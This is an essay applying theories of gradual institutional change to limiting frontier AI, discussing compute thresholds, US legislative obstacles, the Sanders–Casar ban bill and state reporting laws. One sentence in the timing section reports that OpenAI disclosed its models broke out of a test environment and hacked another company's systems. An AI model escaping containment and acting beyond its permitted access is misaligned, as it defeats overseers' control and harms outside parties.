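# Layering, conversion and drift as ways to limit frontier AI against an entrenched industry

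## Gradual institutional change and what counts as an AI limit

Gradual institutional change is the process by which political rules come to do something new through small steps, without the old rules having to be abolished. Political scientists developed the idea by studying welfare states, parliaments and financial systems, where rules with powerful defenders had lasted for decades yet ended up working quite differently. Limits on artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because the companies that build the most powerful AI systems have the money and the motive to resist them. Limits might still build up out of reporting laws, export rules and powers that agencies already hold. Whether this can work is an open question, separate from whether such limits would be good.

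### Why institutions resist change

Political scientists define an institution as a relatively enduring set of rules that shapes and constrains behaviour. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, counts large public policies as institutions, so a law on AI would also qualify. Such rules gain defenders because people save, invest and build organisations on the expectation that they will last, and each year of this makes the rules harder to abandon. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, analysed this as path dependence and traced it to increasing returns, meaning that a course of action becomes more attractive the longer people follow it, until reversing it can be almost impossible. Pierson thought politics especially prone to this, and the Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path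 Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons: political goals depend on collective action, institutions are densely packed, people in authority can use it to widen their advantage over others, and politics is complex and opaque.

Formal procedure is another obstacle. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a party in a governing coalition. In Hacker's summary of the argument, policy is more stable when veto players are more numerous, further apart in ideology and more united internally.

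Scholars who held this picture had trouble explaining change and tended to attribute it to shocks. In their account, institutions lasted until a war, a depression or a revolution opened a period called a critical juncture, and then a new set of rules locked in. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a collection of studies of rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen set out a different model, in which incremental steps add up to transform an institution. They wrote in the introduction that earlier researchers either understated how much was changing or classed every change they saw as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going.

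### The five modes

Streeck and Thelen distinguished five modes of gradual change, which *The Gradual Transformation of the Polish Public Science System* defines compactly. Most of the standard examples come from Mahoney and Thelen, who refined the scheme in their 2010 essay *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*.

Displacement is the replacement of existing rules with new ones. It is often abrupt, but it can also be slow. In China and Cuba, for example, market institutions developed in competition with state-controlled ones and drew people away from them.

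In layering, reformers keep the existing rules and add new ones beside or on top of them. For example, a legislature can add vouchers to a school system without closing any neighbourhood schools, though over time the vouchers may upset the local financing those schools rely on. Layering suits people who are too weak to change the original rule, because its defenders can often save it but fail to stop an amendment.

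In conversion, the wording stays the same, but officials, courts or new leaders use an existing rule or organisation for a new purpose. The YMCA, for example, moved over many years from a religious mission to a broader community one. Mahoney and Thelen argue that there is always room for conversion, because no rule is precise enough for every case and the people who enforce a rule are often not those who wrote it.

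Drift also leaves a rule's wording alone, but the rule's effect changes because circumstances do. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by declining to shift parliamentary seats toward the growing cities, so the existing electoral map came to have a different effect. Drift may be accidental, or it may result from hard work by people who want to keep the rule from being updated.

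The fifth mode, exhaustion, is the gradual breakdown of rules through misuse or overextension. Mahoney and Thelen's version keeps only the other four.

Hacker had already used three of these modes (drift, conversion and layering) in his 2004 article. He counts a new, free-standing policy that competes with an old one as layering, while Mahoney and Thelen describe layering more narrowly, as amendments, revisions or additions to what exists. The wider sense is more useful for AI because AI law is young and has little text of its own to amend. Both works also try to predict which mode will occur from how easily opponents can block a change and how much discretion (room for interpretation and enforcement) a rule leaves to those who apply it.

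Mahoney and Thelen cite the British House of Lords as evidence that small reforms can add up. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish the chamber. At the start of the twentieth century, the Lords were overwhelmingly hereditary peers and could reject any bill. The Parliament Act of 1911 ended their veto over money bills and, for most other bills, replaced it with a power to delay of about two years. The Life Peerages Act of 1958 let governments appoint members for life alongside the hereditary ones, a very pure case of layering. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers. The chamber was never abolished, but by 2000 it had changed from an aristocratic assembly with an absolute veto into a mostly appointed body that revises and delays bills.

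The Lords accepted the 1911 Act only because the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them, so even the first small step needed something close to a constitutional crisis. The sequence also took 88 years, while AI developers release new models several times a year.

### Frontier AI and compute thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time, which a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Because the frontier keeps moving, a law that named particular models would soon miss the ones that matter. Legislators have therefore often turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For large language models a common estimate is

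C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters that its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and so attaches extra duties to it. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The model in the example would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one.

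Regulators like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because a very large training run needs chips and electricity that are hard to hide. But compute measures only what goes into a model, so two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, and better methods let later developers reach the same ability with less compute. A threshold also determines only who a rule covers, and the rule itself may require a form or forbid the training run.

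### From disclosure to a cap

A limit on AI is a rule that can stop, delay or cap its training, deployment or supply. Most rules on frontier developers do less, and it helps to rank them on a four-step scale. A company about to train a model above some compute threshold can serve as an example.

The lowest step is disclosure. The company must tell a regulator or the public things such as how it tests its models, what risks it found and which incidents occurred. It may train and sell whatever it likes as long as it reports. A legal obligation to disclose is called a reporting duty.

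The next step is an outside audit, in which an independent examiner checks whether the company's account is true or whether the company does what it promised. A bad audit may scare customers and insurers, and it gives officials something to act on, but the company still decides whether to go ahead.

Under conditional permission, a company may not train, release or export a model until it meets some condition, and an official can refuse permission. Most countries regulate medicines this way, requiring a manufacturer to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new drug.

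The top step is a cap or ban. A cap might forbid every training run above a given size, and a ban might forbid a whole type of system. Even a company with an excellent safety record would not be exempt.

Limits begin at conditional permission, because that is the first step at which somebody outside the company has the legal power to refuse. A law's name is a poor guide to whether it sets a limit. An audit law under which a failed audit blocks release is conditional permission, and a reporting law that makes a company wait thirty days after filing contains a small limit. A licence that officials never refuse does little to limit companies in practice. A developer's own decision to pause falls outside the ladder, since the developer can end the pause whenever it chooses. The steps also don't track expense, since a thorough audit can cost a company more than a light licence.

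### The industry's stake

An industry is entrenched when firms, investors and dependants hold stakes that give them the means and the motive to block new rules. The stakes in AI are large. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Much of that is for data centres, though not all of it is for AI. Nvidia, which designs chips for data centres, had $89 billion in data-centre revenue in a single quarter (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, Fortune, August 2026). AI developers earn less but are growing fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source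 says*, August 2026).

Spending on this scale produces the increasing returns Pierson described. A data centre repays its cost only if people keep training and using models in it, so its owners, lenders, builders and power suppliers all gain a stake in that continuing. Hacker attributes a policy's durability to large organisations with high set-up costs, organised groups that benefit, and long commitments on which people base important decisions. In AI, all of these now support a status quo with few limits.

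No AI company is a veto player in Tsebelis's strict sense, because no constitution requires its consent to a law. Mahoney and Thelen use a looser definition that includes actors who can block change by means outside formal institutions. Lobbying, campaign money and the threat to move elsewhere would all count. The firms do not always want the same thing, however. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured a form of conditional permission, in which a new agency would license the most capable models.

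### One target or many

A treaty or a comprehensive statute gives opponents one thing to defeat. In the United States a treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can stop it in a full Senate. A large bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents need to win at only one of these points. Small changes are spread across agencies, courts, state legislatures and foreign governments, and a company that is strong in one may be weak in another. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of an independent central bank, which may hold a powerful veto over changes to financial institutions but none over welfare.

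Suppose, for illustration, that opponents can block any single measure four times out of five. One large bill then has a 20% chance of passing. If reformers try ten small measures instead, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But that one may be only a disclosure rule. If a real limit needs three steps, each building on the last, then even with a 60% chance at each step, the chance that all three succeed is only 0.6³, or about 22%. The outcomes are also not independent, because one federal act that overrides state law (preemption) could remove a dozen state measures at once. Trying many small measures therefore has a clear advantage when one can substitute for another, but much less of an advantage when each step depends on the one before.

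A deeper reason for doubt is that the theory comes from a case in which reformers wanted to weaken protections. Hacker's reformers opposed the American welfare state, and Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, quotes his conclusion that conservatives had not needed to pass major reforms to get much of what they wanted; it was often enough to block others from updating the programmes. People who want to limit AI start with few protections and have to build new ones, because if nothing happens, AI development goes on without limits. Farrell advised defenders of the welfare state to pursue a comprehensive programme to update it, which is the sort of large, visible legislation that the gradual route is supposed to avoid.

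People who want to limit AI do share one difficulty with opponents of the welfare state. Hacker recounts Pierson's argument that cutting a social programme imposes concentrated losses on an organised constituency in return for diffuse gains. A limit on AI would do the same to a few very rich companies. It is therefore reasonable for people who want limits to study how the welfare state's opponents got around this problem, as long as they remember that inertia helped those opponents.

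Gradual change has turned a weak law into a strong policy at least once. Mahoney and Thelen retell Robert Lieberman's account of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The agency's powers were extremely weak, more or less by design, because a stronger version could not have passed. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The agency had the support of an organised movement and willing judges, and efforts to limit frontier AI may have neither. Mahoney and Thelen note that the gap between a rule and its enforcement can lead to either expansion or slippage. Capoccia, a political scientist at Oxford, goes further and argues that existing institutions may let incumbents channel,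 delay or prevent gradual change from below, particularly where those institutions give them power over the timing of reform.

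## Working out which route is open

Anyone who wants to change a policy has to decide whether to work within it or replace it. Hacker asks how easily people can reach their goal under the existing rules and how hard it would be to get new ones. Depending on the answers, he expects one of four kinds of change. Mahoney and Thelen adapted his scheme in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. The two versions differ on which route is open to people who want limits on AI, and it helps to know why before relying on either.

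### The two grids

One axis of Hacker's grid measures barriers to formal change, which are high when a political system has many veto players, sharply divided parties or procedures that favour the status quo. The other measures barriers to internal conversion, or how hard it is to turn a policy to new ends without changing its text. Barriers to conversion depend on how much discretion the rules leave and how strong the policy's defenders are. They are high for US Social Security, because precise formulas set each retired worker's benefit and older Americans organise against cuts. They are low for tax breaks for workplace benefits, because an employer may use a subsidised pension to win goodwill or to keep a union out, or may offer no pension at all.

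Mahoney and Thelen keep discretion on one axis and put the power of the status quo's defenders to block change, formally or otherwise, on the other. They also name the type of actor who tends to do well in each cell.

| Power to block change | Discretion in applying the rule | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect | Their typical agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Drift | Layering | Subversives |
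| Strong | Wide | Conversion | Drift | Parasitic symbionts |
| Weak | Little | Layering | Displacement | Insurrectionaries |
| Weak | Wide | Revision | Conversion | Opportunists |

Hacker uses "revision" to mean formally reforming, replacing or abolishing a policy, so it includes displacement. His example is the 1996 overhaul of American cash welfare, whose recipients were too poorly organised to defend it. The two works' axes match only approximately, since Hacker counts a policy's supporters under conversion, but their answers still differ in every row.

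### Why they disagree

The row with strong vetoes and wide discretion matters most for AI because it describes an agency with a broad mandate under a deadlocked Congress. Hacker expects conversion there. In his scheme, the deadlock stops only new legislation, and a policy whose defenders could also stop the agency would belong in a different row. Mahoney and Thelen put all defenders on the veto axis and hold that they can block changes in how officials apply a rule as well as changes to its text. If so, the agency is as constrained as Congress, and the likely result is neglect.

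The works also define drift differently. For Hacker, drift occurs when circumstances change and nobody can adapt the policy or replace it. His classic example is a 1974 law on employee benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted employers from state insurance regulation if they financed their workers' health plans themselves. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to keep Congress from revising the clause while the number of uninsured Americans rose. Mahoney and Thelen also count lax enforcement as drift. Their example is the federal workplace safety agency, which has enforced the same statute much more vigorously under some presidents than others. Officials can neglect a rule only if they have discretion, which is why drift appears in a different row of their grid.

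Hacker and Mahoney and Thelen also place layering under different conditions, for a similar reason. Hacker uses the term for free-standing policies, which need a legislature willing to pass them, while Mahoney and Thelen use it for amendments, which may get through even when opponents are strong.

Someone who followed Hacker would therefore ask an agency to act under a broad existing mandate. Someone who followed Mahoney and Thelen would first find out whether the industry can influence that agency through the White House, the courts or the choice of officials. American chip policy partly supports both approaches. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Yet in November 2026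 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules without waiting for Congress. This suggests that an industry's hold on an agency can weaken within a year, so any judgment about which route is open needs regular updating.

### The people who make the changes

Mahoney and Thelen sort change agents by whether they want to preserve an institution and whether they follow its rules. Insurrectionaries do neither and mobilise openly against it. Subversives also want to get rid of the institution but obey its rules while they wait. In Brazil, for example, health activists worked inside the military regime's institutions and built a decentralised system at local level, which later became the national model.

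Symbionts want an institution to survive because they profit from it, but they don't follow its rules. Parasitic symbionts damage the institution in the process. For example, Kenyan fraudsters sold fake land documents to people who trusted genuine ones, and each fraud weakened the trust they relied on. Mutualistic symbionts break the letter of a rule to serve its purpose.

Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers. In 1981, a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker than before.

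Each of the four roles has a likely example in AI policy. Campaigners for an outright ban come closest to insurrectionaries, although they work through Congress and break no rules. A legislator who votes for a reporting duty, hoping it will one day support a licence, is a subversive. A developer that split one training run into two to stay under a compute threshold would be a parasitic symbiont. An agency head who could stretch an old power but prefers to wait is an opportunist. Mahoney and Thelen observe that opportunists help the status quo by not acting. One company may play several of these roles under different laws.

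### The United States after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the split at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Republicans remain in control until the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Consenting to a treaty takes 67 votes in a full chamber, so the caucus would need eleven. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber (290 of 435 members in the House), so it would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

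The Senate could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, and budget bills are already exempt if they stick to taxes and spending, but the president could still veto a bill passed either way. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A limit he would sign needs four Republican senators, while one he would veto needs eleven plus about thirty House Republicans, so his opposition is a bigger obstacle than the 60-vote rule.

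Hacker's history suggests that partial control of government can be enough for layering. Opponents of the welfare state relied mostly on drift in the 1980s and 1990s, but they turned to layering whenever they gained power, as they did after Reagan's election and again after Republicans captured Congress. The other party still held part of the federal government both times, yet these opponents were able to create tax breaks for private benefits that compete with public programmes. Partial control may achieve less for limits on AI, because tax breaks give money to identifiable people, while a limit on AI takes money from some very rich companies.

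### Who can block each instrument

The table runs from the instruments with the most obstacles at federal level to state law, which needs no federal consent at all.

| Instrument | Who can block it | Position for January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president; 34 senators | Trump opposes it; eleven Republican votes short |
| Ordinary statute | Committee leaders; either chamber; 41 senators; the president | Four Republican senators short with his signature, eleven without |
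| Must-pass rider | The same people, and the negotiators who settle the final text | Blockers may have to hold up the whole bill |
| Executive agreement | The president; the foreign partner | Trump decides |
| Agency rule | The president; the agency head; the courts | Trump's appointees decide, then judges |
| Agency guidance | The president; the agency head | Trump's appointees decide |
| State law | The state legislature and governor; later, Congress or the courts | Democrats hold 30 governorships |

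A rider is a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject, usually one that Congress feels obliged to pass. Lawmakers are trying to add chip restrictions to the 2027 defence authorisation bill this way. The formal votes are the same as for any statute, but opponents have to explain why blocking the restrictions is worth delaying the defence budget. One candidate, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support including chip restrictions in the final text. The ban would limit supply, but only for Chinese buyers.

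Executive agreements, agency rules and guidance have the fewest people who can block them, but the president can block all three. A president who wanted limits could use them to move fast, though a successor could undo much of the work almost as fast. An executive agreement usually cannot impose duties on companies unless a statute already allows it, and guidance doesn't bind anyone. Agency rules are binding, but courts can strike them down, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

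State law is the only instrument on the list that Trump does not have to approve. Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control in six more states, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. A state can choose any step from disclosure to a cap. A rule in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered, would be hard for them to ignore, though Congress could still preempt it.

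No single cell of the table describes the United States, so a reformer needs to place each rule separately. Congress is still in the upper half for anything the president opposes, though it has moved down a little. A state with one party in full control belongs in the lower half, where Hacker expects layering or revision and Mahoney and Thelen expect displacement or conversion.

### The pause bills as the displacement option

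Some members of Congress want to skip the gradual route and take the two highest steps on the scale from disclosure to a cap at once. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and halt work on the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had staff and safety rules. After that, developers would need a federal charter, and every advanced model would need approval before release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would also ban what Casar called "AI building AI". People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction. The sponsors took these penalties from the law on nuclear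 weapons.

Much depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Developers could plausibly have feared that this covered models already on sale. By the time the sponsors presented the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most tasks to count. Both versions also covered any system able to plan the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability.

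Sanders had proposed a narrower version in March, in a bill that the Senate sent to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would place a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would restrict the buildings and power supply that training needs, so it would not need to define a dangerous model. But it would also apply to data centres that have little to do with frontier AI.

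The September bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, which they have now done. Bills still pending when a Congress ends lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if all 56 Senate Democrats voted for it, and nobody has shown that they would, it would be four votes short of ending debate and eleven short of overriding a veto. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Those agreements depend on other governments, and a hostile president could make little effort to pursue them.

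Displacement therefore looks closed until at least January 2029, when the next president takes office, unless Trump changes his mind. The bill may still help the other routes. Its prison terms can make an audit law look moderate, and parts of it, such as approval before release, could return as amendments to other legislation. But the bill could also frighten companies into fighting harder against every small measure. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

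### Europe and China

The European Union already has a comprehensive statute, the AI Act, so people who want limits there start with a text that can be reinterpreted. Amending it requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states. Without an amendment, the Commission can still adjust the compute threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the developer if it refuses. Hacker expects conversion when barriers to formal change are high and officials have this much discretion. On Mahoney and Thelen's account, it also matters whether companies and national governments can discourage the Commission from using its powers.

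In China, few people outside the Communist Party's leadership can stop a rule, and ministries have wide discretion. Since 2023 China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This is already a form of conditional permission, though the conditions mainly concern political content. China is in the bottom row of both grids, where change is easy if the leadership wants it. The main uncertainty is what the leaders want, which neither grid helps to determine.

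### Whether the modes explain anything

Daniel Béland, a political scientist at McGill University, and others have objected that layering, conversion and drift describe change without explaining it. The same bill can also fit more than one label. The Sanders and Casar bill is displacement if judged by its effect, because companies that now need nobody's permission would need a charter. It could also be layering by Hacker's definition, since it would set up a new department without abolishing any existing agency. The categories of change agent have a related weakness. Mahoney and Thelen define subversives as people who obey the rules of an institution they want to replace, so it is not very surprising that they add new rules at the edges.

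A defender of the grids can answer that they state conditions in advance and so can be proved wrong. For an agency with a broad mandate under a deadlocked Congress, Hacker predicts the opposite of what Mahoney and Thelen predict, and two more years of divided government will provide cases. If agencies extend old powers to AI, Hacker's version gains support, and if they let those powers lapse, Mahoney and Thelen's does. The test works only if someone chooses the indicators of change beforehand. It also requires a way to measure discretion, which Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, considers difficult except where a rule sets a number, such as a minimum wage. Discretion would therefore be easier to measure under a compute threshold than under a rule that uses a phrase such as "catastrophic risk."

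The objection is stronger on the direction of change. The French labour laws left plenty of discretion, which employers used to achieve the opposite of what the government wanted. The government could have used a grid to predict that conversion was likely, but not who would carry it out. Béland's own remedy is to pay more attention to ideas, since people's beliefs about what a policy is for affect how they use it. For AI, this means wide discretion is as useful to an official who wants to promote the industry as to one who wants to restrain it. The grids are more useful for ruling out routes than for predicting that a limit will follow.

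### Who controls the timing

Capoccia thinks both grids treat institutions as too easy to reshape, and he describes two ways an existing institution can strengthen its defenders.

When many connected laws rely on the same categories, judges and officials come to protect those categories, because their reputations depend on consistency and because precedent saves them work. West Germany's post-war constitution and its highest court distinguished legitimate politics from threats to the democratic order, and laws on parties, free speech and public employment all followed that distinction. It survived decades of controversy. Even after a 2003 attempt to ban a far-right party failed when it emerged that the state had many informers in the party, the authorities later applied for a ban again.

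The other is control over timing. If a scandal forces the people in charge to put reform on the agenda but they still decide when to act, they can announce a review, wait until the public loses interest, and then pass something cosmetic or nothing. French governments did this repeatedly in the 2000s, when they responded to outrage over executive pay by handing the issue to industry committees. In the Netherlands in the 1990s, talks on shareholder rights lasted two years and produced a compromise close to the companies' position. By then the press had moved on, and managers stopped even that compromise from becoming law.

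Mahoney and Thelen could reply that delay is a kind of veto, which their axis already covers. That is partly right, but a veto normally leaves a record of who refused, whereas delay can defeat a reform that most people support without anyone having to vote against it. Delay would therefore be easy to miss when counting seats.

The argument about categories seems weaker for AI, at least for now. Capoccia expects gradual change to be easier where connected rules use inconsistent categories, as American rules on AI do. They treat an advanced chip as a security risk if the buyer is Chinese and as an ordinary product if the buyer is American. Trump has also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If the change lasted, it would blur the line that Sanders and Casar try to draw in their bill. But the new vocabulary is only a few months old and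 far less established than a line of German case law that goes back to 1952.

Timing is the more serious problem. Public interest is high now, with more than half of voters telling an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and such disputes can take months. The president can also wait. However, Capoccia's mechanism depends on public attention fading, and AI companies may keep reviving that attention. Scripps News describes months of growing calls for regulation, during which OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company's systems.

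Reformers can also write rules that keep their opponents from controlling the timing. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, development would stay frozen until the new department had finished its work, so anyone who delayed the department would prolong the freeze. The bill will not pass soon, but a small measure can work the same way, for example by blocking a model's release until a regulator has received and checked the developer's safety report. The annual defence bill is a more modest option, since it gives Congress a date by which it has to decide, even if the public has stopped paying attention.

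## Adding reporting duties on top of existing law

Replacing existing law outright looks impossible in the United States for now, so most new American rules on frontier AI have been layered on top of it, nearly all of them as reporting duties. The federal government tried a reporting duty in 2023 and abandoned it within fifteen months, and three states have since enacted their own. The European Union and China have also added layers, but to stronger existing law.

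### Why reporting duties are easy to add

A developer has less reason to fight a reporting duty than a licence. Reporting also takes little time. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, estimated that its proposed reports on frontier AI would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to file. If 15 did, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or two months of one person's time.

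Developers often already do much of what new reporting duties require. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. The law also lets a company put the required information in its system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model.

A small addition can matter later because it may grow faster than the law it was added to, which Streeck and Thelen called differential growth. Once a duty exists, officials hire staff to handle the reports, and auditors and lawyers begin to earn income from it. Legislators elsewhere can also copy a text that has already survived lobbying. But growth isn't automatic, and the federal attempt ended before any of this could happen.

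### The federal attempt

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, by executive order, to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can support national defence. The new layer therefore depended on conversion, because officials were using an old power over industrial supply for AI safety.

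BIS sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed permanent quarterly reports that September. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would have to notify BIS if it planned to conduct, within the next six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have to report a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal networking. A cluster running at that peak would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days.

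BIS would then send the company questions, to be answered within 30 days. The questions would cover the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous behaviour. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had stopped.

A company planning a training run for September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April. No later American law gives officials that much notice before training begins.

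Some commenters objected to the design, including Omaar (2024), who criticised its reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

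If BIS had finished the rule in time, the new administration would normally have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it. Instead, the president needed only a signature to revoke the order on which the proposal relied. The reporting layer had not lasted long enough to gain defenders, and the companies that knew it best were the ones it burdened. A later president could order similar reports, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

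### California tries twice

California's first attempt went well beyond reporting. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, undergo an independent audit every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, which made it a limit, or close to one. No official would have approved models in advance, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

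Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they stressed transparency. Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around their report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report may have signaled to Wiener that he could go ahead. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 became weaker in most respects before it passed. One draft required audits starting in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. A later analysis by the committee lists further concessions. Companies with revenue below $500 million could file a lighter report, some kinds of reportable incident now had to involve actual harm, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million. The enacted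 maximum is $1 million. The definition of catastrophic risk became broader, covering risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people instead of more than 100.

The law has applied since 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in force in the country. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report by the day of release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and must also publish a safety framework. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on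 another reasonable schedule it chooses.

For people who want limits, the most promising clause allows fines for a large developer that breaks its own framework (copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that fails a certain test, that promise becomes a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

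The law also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, a requirement that the Governor of California (2025) listed under "responsiveness". The department can't change the definitions itself, so the legislature would still have to approve any expansion.

### New York and Illinois build on the text

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own bill. Legislators had already dropped an audit duty, but their version still barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened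 to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York's governor signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. This was displacement in form, and it weakened the law before it applied. The new article took much of its text from California and dropped the ban on risky deployments.

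New York did keep several additions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules, which MultiState notes may include further reporting duties. Of the three state laws, New York's can therefore be expanded the most without another vote. But the governor appoints the department's head, so a governor who sided with the industry could stop that expansion.

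Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Many of its core duties come from the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that they stay on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit fairly easily, since the auditor does not have to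 judge whether the model is safe.

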